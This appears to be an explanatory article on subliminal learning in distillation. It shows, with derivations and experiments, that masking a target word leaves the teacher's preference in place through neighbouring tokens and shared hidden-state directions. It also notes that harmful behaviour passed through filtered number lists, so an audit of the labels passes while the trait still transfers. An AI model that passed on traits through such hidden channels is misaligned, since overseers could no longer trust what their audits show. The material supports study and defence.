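# Why masking a target string in distillation labels leaves the preference in place, and what a mask can guarantee

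## Distillation labels and the ways to mask a string

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one, and to train new models on text that an existing model has written. The student may also pick up the teacher's unwanted traits, such as overusing a word, favouring a brand or flattering users. A simple countermeasure is to mask the offending string, which means deleting it from everything the student has to predict. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, the student acquired the teacher's preference despite the mask.

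### Teachers, students and labels

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

In distillation, the teacher supplies the label, the answer that training scores the student's prediction against. A hard label is the single token the teacher produced. A soft label is the teacher's probability for every candidate token. Suppose the text so far is "For running I recommend" and the teacher's probabilities for the next word are 0.6 for Acme (an invented shoe brand), 0.3 for Zenith and 0.1 for Orbit. The hard label is one word drawn from these probabilities, most often Acme. The soft label is all three probabilities.

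*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its present name and explained why the small probabilities in a soft label are useful. An image classifier might give a picture of a BMW a small probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot, and the ratio between the two carries information about how the classifier generalises. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the soft labels of a larger network, which itself made 67.

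Training needs a measure of the distance between the student's probabilities and the label. For soft labels the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose forward form is

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ_i p_T(i) · [log p_T(i) − log p_S(i)]

Here p_T(i) and p_S(i) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token i, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two lists of probabilities agree. A hard label puts all of the teacher's weight on one token, so the formula reduces to −log p_S(label), the ordinary cross-entropy loss used to train language models. Some pipelines instead use the reverse form, KL(p_S ‖ p_T), which swaps the two models.

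The probabilities come from the last step of the network. By that point the model has turned the text so far into a vector h, the hidden state. For each token i it also holds a vector W_i of the same length, the token's unembedding row, and the product of the two is the token's score, or logit:

z_i = W_i · h

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one: p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The rows form the unembedding matrix, and all the other weights make up the network body. Every logit at a given position depends on the same h, so a training step that changes h to adjust one token's logit will usually change other tokens' logits too.

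### Reasons to filter, and subliminal learning

Developers have the clearest reason to mask a string when they do not trust the teacher. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) describes an assistant distilled from an outside model after its developer has removed every occurrence of a brand, organisation or political figure from the loss. A search of the training targets for the name finds nothing, so the audit passes. A developer might also mask words of agreement if the teacher is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with a user's claim whether or not the claim is true, or mask a pet word that the teacher uses in unrelated answers.

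Distilling and then filtering is common practice, and subliminal learning is the best-known reason to doubt it. *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 preprint by Cloud, Le and colleagues that *Nature* published in 2026, coined the term for cases where a student model acquires its teacher's trait from data that does not mention the trait. In the paper's standard example, a liking for owls passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The effect appeared only when both came from the same base model, though later experiments have found it under looser conditions. The paper also proves that one sufficiently small training step on a teacher's outputs cannot move a student with the same starting weights away from the teacher, as measured by the loss that produced the teacher. The proof covers direct training on the teacher's unmodified distribution. A co-author noted in online discussion that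 it does not cover filtered responses, so it does not show whether masking prevents the trait from passing to the student.

### Four masks

Write τ for the target token, the one the developer wants gone. The word "mask" covers at least four different rules.

| Mask | Rule | In the Acme example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Two-sided mask | Remove τ from both models' logits before the softmax, so that the remaining probabilities again sum to one | The label becomes Zenith 0.75, Orbit 0.25, and the student's prediction also covers only those two |
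| (b) Dropped term | Leave τ's term out of the loss but keep the full softmax | The loss adds the terms for Zenith and Orbit and omits the term for Acme |
| (c) Position mask | Skip every position whose label is τ | "For running I recommend Acme shoes" stays in the data, but the word Acme earns no score |
| (d) Example filter | Discard every example that contains the string | The whole sentence goes |

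Madl used the two-sided mask and describes the target as excluded from the loss "on both sides". In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) applied it to a list of ten animals. They had to exclude 43 tokens, because a vocabulary can hold separate entries for the singular, plural and capitalised forms of a word, each with and without a leading space. A developer who masks only one spelling of a brand name leaves the others in the labels.

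Pipelines often drop terms from the loss as a side effect of saving memory. Many keep only the teacher's K most probable tokens at each position. Tang and colleagues used a version that includes the forward-KL terms for only those K tokens, computes both softmaxes over the full vocabulary, and does not rescale the teacher's probabilities for the kept tokens. This treats every token outside the top K as mask (b) treats τ, although no one chose those tokens as targets. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, recommends that developers report K and how they handle the missing tokens. According to the guide, the typical choice is to renormalise over the top K and give the tail a small floor.

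Position masks are routinely used for reasons unrelated to preferences. When a model works through a software task, the transcript mixes tokens the model generated with test logs and file contents inserted by the environment. The same guide assigns a 1 to each generated token and a 0 to each inserted one, which excludes the inserted tokens from the KL loss. Researchers have also used position masks where a trait seems to enter the text, regardless of which word appears there. *Imprinting* (2026) masks the roughly 2% of response positions at which teachers with opposite dispositions would choose different tokens. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports a milder version, which masks only the first token in each example where the teacher departs from the untrained student. This removed between 5.5% and 5.9% of the tokens. With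 60,000 examples, the measured shift towards the teacher's trait fell from 8.5 to 7.1, so most of the effect came from tokens that were still in the loss.

The example filter is the form of masking closest to everyday data cleaning, and it can be very strict. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) keeps only responses made up of exactly ten two-digit numbers separated by spaces. A filter like this removes the string completely when the student trains on hard labels, but not when it trains on soft labels, because the teacher can give the string a high probability at a position where the text contains something else.

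Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, closed this gap by combining two rules. They discarded texts that contained digits or words from the task they were studying, then removed the same kinds of token from the teacher's 32 most probable candidates at every position and renormalised the rest. In their experiments with number sequences, they also restricted the student's distribution to the permitted tokens. For the experiment with ordinary words, they describe restricting only the teacher's list. This difference changes the direction in which training pushes the forbidden token.

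### What each mask does to the target's own logit

The gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as each quantity in the model changes. Training moves the model in the opposite direction, so it raises a logit when the gradient on it is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. For the unmasked forward KL, the gradient on the student's logit for token i is p_S(i) − p_T(i). Hinton and colleagues derived this in 2015, with an extra factor for the softmax temperature, and *MASS* (2026) uses the same expression for language models. If the teacher favours τ more than the student does, the gradient on z_τ is negative and training raises the target's logit. This is the direct route by which a preference passes from teacher to student, and all four masks aim to block it.

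Under the two-sided mask the student's probabilities become

q_S(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j≠τ} exp(z_j), for i ≠ τ

and the teacher's become q_T(i) in the same way. The loss is the KL divergence between q_T and q_S. Since z_τ appears nowhere in it, its derivative with respect to z_τ is exactly zero. The unembedding row W_τ receives no gradient through the logit either. (In models that use one matrix for both input and output, the row can still change when τ occurs in the text that the student reads.) The zero has a less comfortable side. The loss has the same value whether the student gives τ a probability of 0.001 or 0.9, so nothing in it opposes a rise that comes about by some other path.

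Under the dropped term the loss is

L = Σ_{i≠τ} p_T(i) · [log p_T(i) − log p_S(i)]

with p_S still computed over the full vocabulary. The logarithm of the student's probability is log p_S(i) = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j), and for any i other than τ, only the second part contains z_τ. Its derivative is p_S(τ). Each remaining term therefore contributes p_T(i) · p_S(τ) to the gradient. The teacher's weights on those terms add up to 1 − p_T(τ), which gives

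∂L/∂z_τ = (1 − p_T(τ)) · p_S(τ)

This is positive whenever the teacher leaves any probability for other tokens, so training lowers the target's probability even if the developer meant only to ignore the word. The loss is lowest when the student gives τ no probability and divides the rest among the other tokens in the teacher's proportions.

To put numbers on this, let the student in the Acme example start at 0.1 for Acme and 0.45 for each rival.

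| Training rule (forward KL) | Gradient on Acme's logit | Value | Direct effect on Acme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | p_S(τ) − p_T(τ) | −0.50 | Up |
| (a) Two-sided mask | 0 | 0 | None |
| (b) Dropped term | (1 − p_T(τ)) · p_S(τ) | +0.04 | Down |
| (c) Position mask, hard labels, average over samples | (1 − p_T(τ)) · p_S(τ) | +0.04 | Down |

The downward push on the target is proportional to the student's own probability for it, so the push is weak while the target is rare, which is when it would be most useful. For a word that the student uses once in ten thousand times, the push cannot exceed 0.0001, while the gradients on common words may be thousands of times larger. The push becomes strong only after the target's probability has already risen.

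The effect also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL weights each term by the student's probability, so the loss can fall when probability shifts from the words whose terms are kept to the word whose term is dropped. With the numbers above, dropping Acme's term gives a gradient of about −0.18 on its logit, so training raises that logit. The two-sided mask gives the target's logit a gradient of zero under both forward and reverse KL, because it leaves that logit out of the calculation.

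The last row of the table follows from how the teacher produces hard labels. The position mask skips positions where the label is τ. At other positions, the gradient on z_τ is p_S(τ). The teacher produces a token other than τ with probability 1 − p_T(τ), so the average gradient is (1 − p_T(τ)) p_S(τ), the same as for the dropped term. An example filter on hard labels also leaves a gradient of p_S(τ) at every position it keeps. So does a mask that removes τ only from the teacher's soft label, because τ then has zero probability in the label but is still in the student's softmax.

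Soft labels undo this for the position mask and the example filter. If the text continued with Zenith, neither rule would exclude the position, and the soft label there would still contain 0.6 for Acme. The gradient would be −0.50, the same as with no mask.

An early experiment by Hinton and colleagues shows that a student can learn to recognise a class even when training lowers its score for that class. They removed every image of the digit 3 from the student's training data, but the teacher's soft labels for the other digits still included a probability for "3". The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because training had set the constant that the network adds to the score for "3" much too low. After the researchers raised that constant by 3.5, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, although it had seen none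 in training.

### Three separate claims

A developer who reports that a word "was masked" may mean any of three things. The first is that the string is absent from the labels. Anyone with access to the labels can check this by searching the text and, for soft labels, the stored probabilities. The second is that no gradient acts directly on the string's logit, which follows from the loss function by a derivation like the one above. The third is that the student's preference is unchanged, which can be established only by measuring the trained model on prompts outside the training data.

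The two-sided mask guarantees the first and second claims. Dropping the term guarantees only the first, because a gradient still acts on the target's logit. No mask in the table guarantees the third, because the logit is the product z_τ = W_τ · h. A mask can keep W_τ fixed, but h changes whenever the student fits any other token, and raising the score of a token with a similar unembedding row can also raise the target's score. Madl tested single-token brand names under the two-sided mask, and the students' probability for the masked name rose far above its starting value. He concludes that the audit of the labels "checks the wrong boundary".

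The third claim also needs a baseline. Any fine-tuning shifts a model's probabilities somewhat, so a rise in the target's probability after training does not by itself show that the teacher caused it. Tang and colleagues therefore train a second student in the same way from a placebo teacher, which was given synthetic documents that mention no animals, and count only the difference between the two students as transfer.

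## A number word masked in Pythia and Qwen

Madl tested the two-sided mask on one word at a time in two small open models, EleutherAI's Pythia-410M and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and keeps its unembedding matrix separate from its input embedding matrix. Qwen has about 248,000 tokens and uses one matrix for both, which makes it harder to edit the output side alone.

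For each trial Madl chose a target, usually a number word such as "seven" or an animal word such as "owl". He fine-tuned one copy of the base model, the teacher, to favour that word, aiming for a probability of at least 0.20 on held-out prompts and stopping early to keep it fluent. He then trained a second copy, the student, on the teacher's soft labels over sequences of random tokens, with the target masked on both sides. Finally, he measured the student's probability for the target on neutral prompts outside the training data.

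Before training, the student's probability for the target was about 0.00007. After training with the mask, it averaged 0.51 in Pythia over five teacher seeds (range 0.49 to 0.57) and 0.62 in Qwen over three (range 0.56 to 0.74). A Pythia student trained without the mask reached 0.93, so the mask removed less than half of the effect.

A general disturbance from fine-tuning does not explain the rise. In a later run over six sizes of Pythia, Madl also tracked four comparison tokens for each target, which were about as common as the target but had dissimilar unembedding rows. In the same students, the probability of these tokens did not rise, to the precision he reports.

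### How fitting other words moves the masked word

Madl describes the mechanism in words: as the student fits the teacher's probabilities for the remaining tokens, the target's neighbours rise, and the target rises with them. The algebra takes a few lines. With the row W_τ fixed, any change in the target's logit z_τ = W_τ · h has to come through the hidden state h. Each unmasked token v contributes (q_S(v) − q_T(v)) · W_v to the gradient on h, where q_T and q_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities after the mask. One training step of size η applied directly to h therefore moves it by

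Δh = η · Σ_{v≠τ} [q_T(v) − q_S(v)] · W_v

and moves the target's logit by

Δz_τ = W_τ · Δh = η · Σ_{v≠τ} [q_T(v) − q_S(v)] · (W_τ · W_v)

The bracket is positive for tokens to which the teacher assigns more probability than the student does. The product W_τ · W_v is large for neighbour tokens, whose rows point in nearly the same direction as the target's. So the target's logit rises when the teacher's extra probability falls mainly on the target's neighbours.

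A teacher tuned to favour "seven" tends to produce exactly that pattern. The tuning pushes the teacher's hidden state towards the row for "seven", and this also raises "eight" and "nine". Suppose the teacher's hidden state differs from the student's by a small amount a · W_τ, and write c_v for W_τ · W_v. To first order, q_T(v) − q_S(v) equals a · q_S(v) · (c_v − c̄), where c̄ is the average of c_v under q_S. Substituting this into the sum gives

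Δz_τ = η · a · Σ_{v≠τ} q_S(v) · (c_v − c̄)²

The sum is the variance of c_v, so it cannot be negative. In this simplified case, masked training on a teacher that favours the target raises the target's logit unless every remaining token has the same product with the target's row.

Real training adjusts weights and changes h only indirectly. For any set of weights θ and any loss L, the first-order change in the logit after one step of gradient descent is

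Δz_τ ≈ −η · ∇_θ z_τ · ∇_θ L

The target's logit stays unchanged only if this product of gradients is zero. A mask removes z_τ from the formula for L, but both gradients still pass through the same network body, and the mask does not make them perpendicular.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity for an image classifier with two sets of outputs on a shared body. The student trains on one set and is tested on the other. The effect of training input x_u on test input x_o depends on the product W_z · K(x_o, x_u) · W_hᵀ, where W_z and W_h are the two output matrices and K describes how far a weight change that moves the hidden state on x_u also moves it on x_o. For a masked word, the corresponding formula has W_τ · K · W_v in place of W_τ · W_v. The simpler formula is the case where K is a multiple of the identity matrix. If K were zero, nothing the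 student learned on random tokens would affect ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues also prove that, for a single step from shared starting weights, the student's task outputs cannot move against the teacher's training signal, which parallels the variance result above.

To first order, an increase in the target's logit raises its probability only if that increase exceeds the average logit change, weighted by current probabilities.

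### A worked example with three words

This example uses invented numbers. The vocabulary has three words, with unembedding rows seven = (1, 0, 0), eight = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and table = (0, 0, 1). The student's hidden state starts at zero, so each word has a probability of 0.333. The developer masks "seven", and the teacher's masked label is 0.9 for "eight" and 0.1 for "table". The step size η is 1.

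After the mask, the student gives 0.5 to each remaining word. The differences from the teacher are +0.4 for "eight" and −0.4 for "table". One step moves the hidden state to

0.4 · (0.8, 0.6, 0) − 0.4 · (0, 0, 1) = (0.32, 0.24, −0.4)

The new logits are 0.32 for "seven", 0.4 for "eight" and −0.4 for "table", and the probability of "seven" rises from 0.333 to 0.389. If training continues until the student matches the masked label exactly, "seven" ends at 0.419 and the masked loss is zero.

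Two changes to the set-up stop the rise. The first removes the component of the "seven" row that lies along the "eight" row, leaving (0.36, −0.48, 0). The dot product of the two rows is then zero, so the logit for "seven" stays at zero and its probability falls as "eight" takes a larger share. The second masks "eight" as well as "seven". Only "table" is left, and both masked distributions give it a probability of 1, so there is nothing to learn.

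| Set-up | Logit of "seven" after one step | Probability after one step | Probability once the student matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seven" masked | 0.32 | 0.389 | 0.419 |
| "Seven" masked, its row orthogonalised against "eight" | 0 | 0.316 | 0.231 |
| "Seven" and "eight" masked | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Teachers that give "seven" very different probabilities can produce the same masked label. A teacher with the same rows and a hidden state of (2.75, 0, 0) gives "seven" 0.61, "eight" 0.35 and "table" 0.04. Masking "seven" leaves 0.9 for "eight" and 0.1 for "table". A teacher with a hidden state of (0, 3.66, 0) gives "seven" only 0.09 but produces the same masked label. In both cases, the trained student gives "seven" a probability of 0.419. Masked transfer is thus a side effect of the geometry, and it can give a student a preference its teacher never had.

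The dropped-term mask directly pushes down the target's logit, which works against this rise. With the teacher that gives "seven" 0.61, the first step raises "seven" only to 0.340, and further steps eventually lower it. Madl's results do not measure how much this push would help in a real model.

### Removing and adding the neighbours

The logit rises in the real models fit the formula. With "seven" masked, the tokens that gained most included "eight", "nine" and "six". With "owl" masked, they included other spellings of "owl" and the word "eagle". Across the Pythia vocabulary, the rank correlation between a token's similarity to the target and its rise in logit was +0.44. This correlation could have other causes, so Madl intervened on the neighbours directly. The table gives the target's probability in Pythia-410M after each change.

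| Change | Target's probability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Target masked, nothing else changed | 0.49 | |
| Top 5 neighbours also masked | 0.33 | 0.49 with 5 random tokens masked |
| Top 20 neighbours also masked | 0.21 | 0.49 with 20 random tokens masked |
| Top 100 neighbours also masked | 0.03 | 0.49 with 100 random tokens masked |
| Teacher's logits kept for the neighbours only, base model's used elsewhere | 0.44 | No transfer with random tokens in place of neighbours |
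| No tuned teacher, mass of 0.2 added to the neighbours | 0.07 | At most 0.0002 with the mass on random tokens |
| No tuned teacher, mass of 0.4 added to the neighbours | 0.13 | At most 0.0002 with the mass on random tokens |

The random tokens matched the neighbours in frequency, so the amount of masking does not explain the fall. The effect is also spread across many tokens. Masking the five closest neighbours removed only a third of it, and masking a hundred still left the target at several hundred times its starting probability. Madl's neighbour-masking figures come from a single run, so the individual values are less certain than the steep decline.

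For the last two rows, he used no teacher tuned to favour the target. He took the base model's probabilities, added mass to the target's neighbours in proportion to their similarity to it, and trained a fresh student on the result with the target masked. The target's probability still rose about a thousandfold or more. The same test raised it to between 0.06 and 0.16 in three separately trained model families, with five targets in each. Mass on the neighbours is therefore enough to produce masked transfer, but it does not by itself account for the full size of the effect, which reached 0.49 with a tuned teacher.

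### Orthogonalising the target's row

Madl's other main intervention, orthogonalisation, edits the trained student rather than its labels. It removes from W_τ the components along the rows of its closest neighbours, as in the second row of the worked example. In Pythia-410M this cut the target's probability from about 0.5 to below 0.001. As a placebo, he removed the components along an equal number of random directions, and the probability did not change.

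The edit had little other effect. On neutral text, the edited model chose the same most likely next token as the unedited one at every position, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed at 24.4. When trained without the mask, the student still reached a probability of 0.93 for the target. The result held for five teacher seeds and eight targets in Pythia, and removing part of the overlap lowered the target's probability by a corresponding amount. In a test on one target at 6.9 billion parameters, the edit lowered the probability from 0.54 to 0.0000004.

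Subtracting the shared components also shortens the row, and a short row yields a small logit whatever the hidden state, so the shortening alone could explain the result. The placebo cannot rule this out. It removes a few random directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions, which contain very little of any one row, so it shortens the row far less than the targeted edit does. Madl acknowledges that orthogonalisation alone cannot separate the effect of removing the shared components from the effect of shortening the row.

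He answers the objection with a test that relies on the mask. The masked loss does not contain W_τ, so the target's row does not affect how training changes the network body. He could therefore train one student and then read out the target with each of 27 substitute rows, chosen to vary in their similarity to the average neighbour. Rows with no similarity, including the intact row of an unrelated token, gave the target a probability of zero. The target's logit tended to rise more for rows with greater similarity, which was fixed in advance. The rank correlation was 0.73, and 0.62 when he repeated the test at 6.9 billion parameters. The probability fell back only for the most similar rows, which were so close to the neighbours' rows that the target and its neighbours split the same probability.

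The mass-injection test also leaves W_τ unchanged, so the two tests together are good evidence that overlap with the neighbours is what matters. Orthogonalisation can also serve as a repair when the developer knows the target, but here it is mainly useful as evidence about the mechanism.

### One direction in the network body

Madl also froze the unembedding matrix and trained only the body. The target still reached 0.54 under the mask, so the output rows don't need to change. The student learns a shift in its hidden state, and the existing rows turn that shift into a higher probability for the target.

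Madl measured the shift by comparing the student's logits with those of the base model. For each of six targets, a single direction in the hidden state explained at least 99.0% of the variance in the difference, with an average of 99.5%.

This agrees with *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which studied students trained on number sequences. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. The paper found that a system prompt such as "You love cats." acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a closely aligned one. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference.

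The two experiments found transfer under different conditions. Blank and colleagues obtained subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and they argue that it does not pass between different models. Madl's students trained all their weights, and the preference did pass between models, probably because the labels carry different information. A list of numbers has no obvious connection with cats, so the student has to pick up the direction from quirks of the particular model. Labels that make "eight", "nine" and "six" more likely indicate "seven" almost directly.

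### Hard labels and ordinary text

Soft labels over random tokens are an unusual training set, and Madl varied both the labels and the tokens. He first replaced each soft label with a single token sampled from the teacher's distribution with the target removed. The target reached 0.54, against 0.52 with soft labels. He then used greedy labels, the teacher's most probable remaining token. The average over six targets was 0.51, against 0.55 with soft labels, and orthogonalisation again brought it close to zero.

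The formula accounts for this. In the worked example, the greedy label is "eight". The bracket for "eight" grows from 0.4 to 0.5, so the first step raises "seven" slightly more than it does with the soft label. Hiding the teacher's full probabilities does not help if the teacher's most likely word after masking is a neighbour of the target.

The training text made more difference. When the student trained on coherent text written by the base model, the target reached 0.23, less than half the value with random tokens. With natural text from which Madl had deleted the target, the rise was 0.15 after subtracting a control, against 0.49 for random tokens. This is expected because a random sequence gives little reason to predict any particular word, so the teacher's preference dominates the label. In ordinary text, the context largely determines the next word. The natural-text figure is probably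 the better guide to practice, and it is still a very large rise for a word that starts at 0.00007.

The effect was much weaker for a preferred digit in number sequences. With the digit masked, its probability reached only 0.017 on average over six digits, about 110 times the starting value. Orthogonalisation removed this rise. The effect was also weak in the unmasked control, where the probability reached 0.07 to 0.23. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines how preferences pass through such sequences when the student sees only sampled tokens, and Madl accepts that divergence tokens may carry most of the signal there.

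### A student with different pretraining

If masked transfer required the teacher and the student to share starting weights, a developer could avoid it by choosing a different base model. Madl first tested this with Pythia-410M-deduped, a separately trained sibling of the teacher's base, as the student. In all eight combinations of teacher strength and masking, it acquired at least as much of the preference as the standard student.

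RedPajama-INCITE-3B was a harder test because its developers trained it independently of Pythia, on different data and with a different architecture. The two models share only a tokenizer, so the teacher's labels refer to the same tokens in both. The masked target averaged 0.58 over twelve words, against 0.53 for a student built on the teacher's own base. Orthogonalisation removed the effect for all four words on which Madl tried it. Masked transfer also occurred in RWKV-4-Pile-3B, a recurrent model without attention, though more weakly.

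This happens because separately trained models tend to arrive at the same neighbours. Madl listed the 40 closest neighbours of each target in Pythia-410M and in its deduped sibling. The average Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.66, or about 32 shared tokens out of 40. The overlap was 0.68 for RedPajama and zero for random tokens. Across 53 words, a student with the teacher's base had less of an advantage on words with more shared neighbours.

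Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a small image classifier in *Learning Through Noise*. They found that transfer depends on whether the two models have compatible output layers, and that their starting weights don't need to match closely. Language models trained on similar text seem to develop this compatibility without anyone arranging it.

Tang and colleagues' result at first appears to contradict Madl's. They trained Pythia-410M on labels from a Pythia-160M teacher that favoured bears, and removing the animal names from the loss eliminated almost all of the preference transfer. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia-160M model, the same mask sharply reduced transfer, but it stayed above the control.

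But Tang and colleagues used a much broader mask than Madl's, removing "bear" and the names of nine other animals, which are among the words most likely to be neighbours of "bear". That makes it closer to Madl's neighbour-masking test, in which the target's probability fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Tang and colleagues also used only the teacher's top-ranked candidates at each position, and trained the student on continuations it had written. The two results are compatible if using a different base model for the student doesn't stop the preference from transferring under a one-word mask, but weakens what remains after a broader one. Testing that would require running both masks on the same pair of models.

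### The softmax bottleneck and model width

Madl attributes the overlap between rows to the softmax bottleneck. A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary from a hidden state with far fewer entries. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the width of the hidden state is about 0.4% of the vocabulary size. The rows therefore cannot all be perpendicular. Some must overlap, so the model cannot set every logit independently.

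This suggests that masked transfer should fade in larger models, because they usually have wider hidden states with the same vocabulary and so more room to keep the rows apart. Madl tested this prediction in Pythia up to 6.9 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 3 up to 4 billion. The Pythia values below are what remains after subtracting the values for the frequency-matched comparison tokens.

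| Pythia model | Masked target's peak probability |
|---|---|
| 70M | 0.02 |
| 410M | 0.51 |
| 1B | 0.52 |
| 1.4B | 0.65 |
| 2.8B | 0.62 |
| 6.9B | 0.57 |

The target's probability rose steeply from the smallest model and then stayed high. In Qwen it was already 0.79 at 0.8 billion parameters and stayed near that level up to 4 billion. In Gemma it rose across all three sizes. Comparisons between families also contradict the prediction that models with a narrower hidden state relative to their vocabulary leak more. The smallest Gemma has the narrowest, but its figure of 0.00056 was the lowest. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Gemma-3-1B have almost the same ratio of width to vocabulary, yet the target's probability reached 0.79 in Qwen and 0.02 in Gemma. Madl therefore rejects the idea that this ratio determines how much leaks.

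The comparison with Gemma is weaker evidence than the trend within Pythia. The teacher built on the smallest Gemma never reached the intended probability of 0.20 for its target, and the 1-billion-parameter teacher reached only 0.19, so their students had less to learn from. The Pythia teachers' probability for the target also rose from 0.29 to 0.55 as size increased. That rise cannot explain the whole trend, because the 6.9B model had the strongest teacher and still scored below the 1.4B model.

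At 1.4 billion parameters, the student's probability peaked at 0.65, higher than that of any of these teachers. The figures may not be strictly comparable, but the two-sided mask allows a student to give a higher probability than its teacher.

The strong overlap between "seven" and "eight" more plausibly comes from training than from a lack of room, which would explain why width makes so little difference. The two words appear in the same contexts, so training would place them close together in a wider model too. A lack of room would force only slight overlaps between most pairs of tokens, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for a thousand dimensions.

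### How common large transfers are

The averages near 0.5 come from a small number of words. Madl also drew fifty targets each for Pythia-1B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, selecting them by frequency and word form without regard to their neighbours. The masked probability rose above 0.30 for 14% of the targets in Pythia and 40% in Qwen, so masking an arbitrary word won't necessarily raise its probability to one half. But 0.30 is a very high threshold for a word that starts near 0.0001, and a much smaller rise could still matter in a deployed product.

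In the same sample, a word's similarity to its neighbours was a poor predictor of how much would leak, with a rank correlation of +0.16 in Pythia and −0.17 in Qwen. This does not refute the neighbour account, because the formula multiplies each similarity by the gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and that gap depends on how tuning changed the particular teacher. The size of the effect therefore can't be predicted from the unembedding matrix alone.

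The single-token results come from one author's preprint, and the effect sizes are ranges over a few seeds. Madl claims a repeated causal pattern but does not offer them as calibrated predictions. He trained in 32-bit precision, and storing the weights at lower precision weakens the effect. He installed the preferences himself, by tuning each teacher towards a single token.

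## Text with every trait word removed: number sequences and paraphrases

A word mask leaves words related to the target in the training data, and the student can learn the preference from them. Researchers have therefore also tested text that contains neither the target nor any related word. Most of this work uses lists of numbers, where the word "owl" cannot appear. Later experiments used prose about unrelated subjects, and one used text written by a model with no special preference. The student acquired the teacher's preference in all of these settings, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the model, the animal and the training method.

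### The owl experiment

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, by telling it in a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's message) that it loved owls. The teacher then continued short lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered its replies to remove any reference to the trait. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, against a baseline of 12%, according to *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a news report on the study (Hughes, 2026).

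The student trained on hard labels, none of which was "owl". These labels slightly lower the logit for "owl" at every position, as they do after an example filter. So the increase in preference must come from changes to the weights that "owl" shares with other words.

The researchers looked for hints of owls that the filter might have missed. Language models prompted to classify the lists could not reliably identify the teacher's trait, and reading many examples by hand revealed nothing. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher also had no effect on a student built on Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba. If the numbers had a general association with owls, Qwen should have been able to learn it too. In another control, the researchers shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its responses, which keeps every number but destroys the order. Tang and colleagues report that this sharply reduced the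 transfer.

Harmful behaviour also passed through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It passed through written reasoning about maths problems too, although they had filtered that reasoning for correct and harmless answers. Some traits did not transfer. One of the researchers said in an online discussion that they had failed to transmit wealth-seeking.

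When a reader repeated the owl experiment and asked for the model's least favourite animal, the fine-tuned model answered "owl" about 1% of the time, compared with less than 0.0005% for the original model. Training may therefore have made the word "owl" more likely in general, as well as making owls a favourite. Tang and colleagues checked for this in Pythia by measuring the probability of the animal's name on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts. The effect was much stronger on questions about preferences, so a general rise in the word's probability cannot account for most of the transfer in their models.

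### The shared-initialisation theorem

Cloud and colleagues' theorem explains part of the effect. It applies to a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher, and the argument is short for a squared-error loss.

1. Let L_T be the loss that created the teacher, for instance its loss on the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". One small training step changes the starting weights by Δθ_T = −ε · ∇L_T.
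2. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the model's outputs on a number list. The teacher's outputs on that list now differ from the student's by J · Δθ_T.
3. One step of training towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by Δθ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δθ_T.
4. The student's loss on the owl sentence changes by ∇L_T · Δθ_S = −(η/ε) · |J · Δθ_T|².

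A square cannot be negative, so to first order the student's loss on the owl sentence cannot rise. It falls if the teacher's step changed the teacher's outputs on the number list. The argument holds even if the list has no connection with owls.

A student with different starting weights has a different J and a different gradient for the owl sentence, so the last line is no longer a square and can have either sign. Madl observed the effect of different starting weights in a small image classifier. Students learned to recognise digits from a teacher with the same random starting weights, although their training included no digit images or labels. They stayed at chance when the teacher had different starting weights.

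The theorem explains why the student should not move away from owls, but its lower limit on the movement towards them is zero, so the change could be too small to notice. It also assumes that the teacher and the student each take a single step, and that the student trains on the teacher's full outputs instead of sampled numbers. One of the theorem's authors wrote that they would not have predicted the experimental results from it. The theorem also doesn't identify which features of a number list push the student towards owls.

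### Entangled tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that particular numbers are tied to particular animals. They call two tokens entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. On their account, a teacher told to love owls gives "owl" a higher probability, which slightly raises the probability of an entangled number such as "087", so that number appears more often in the teacher's lists. A student trained on those lists learns to give "087" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "owl".

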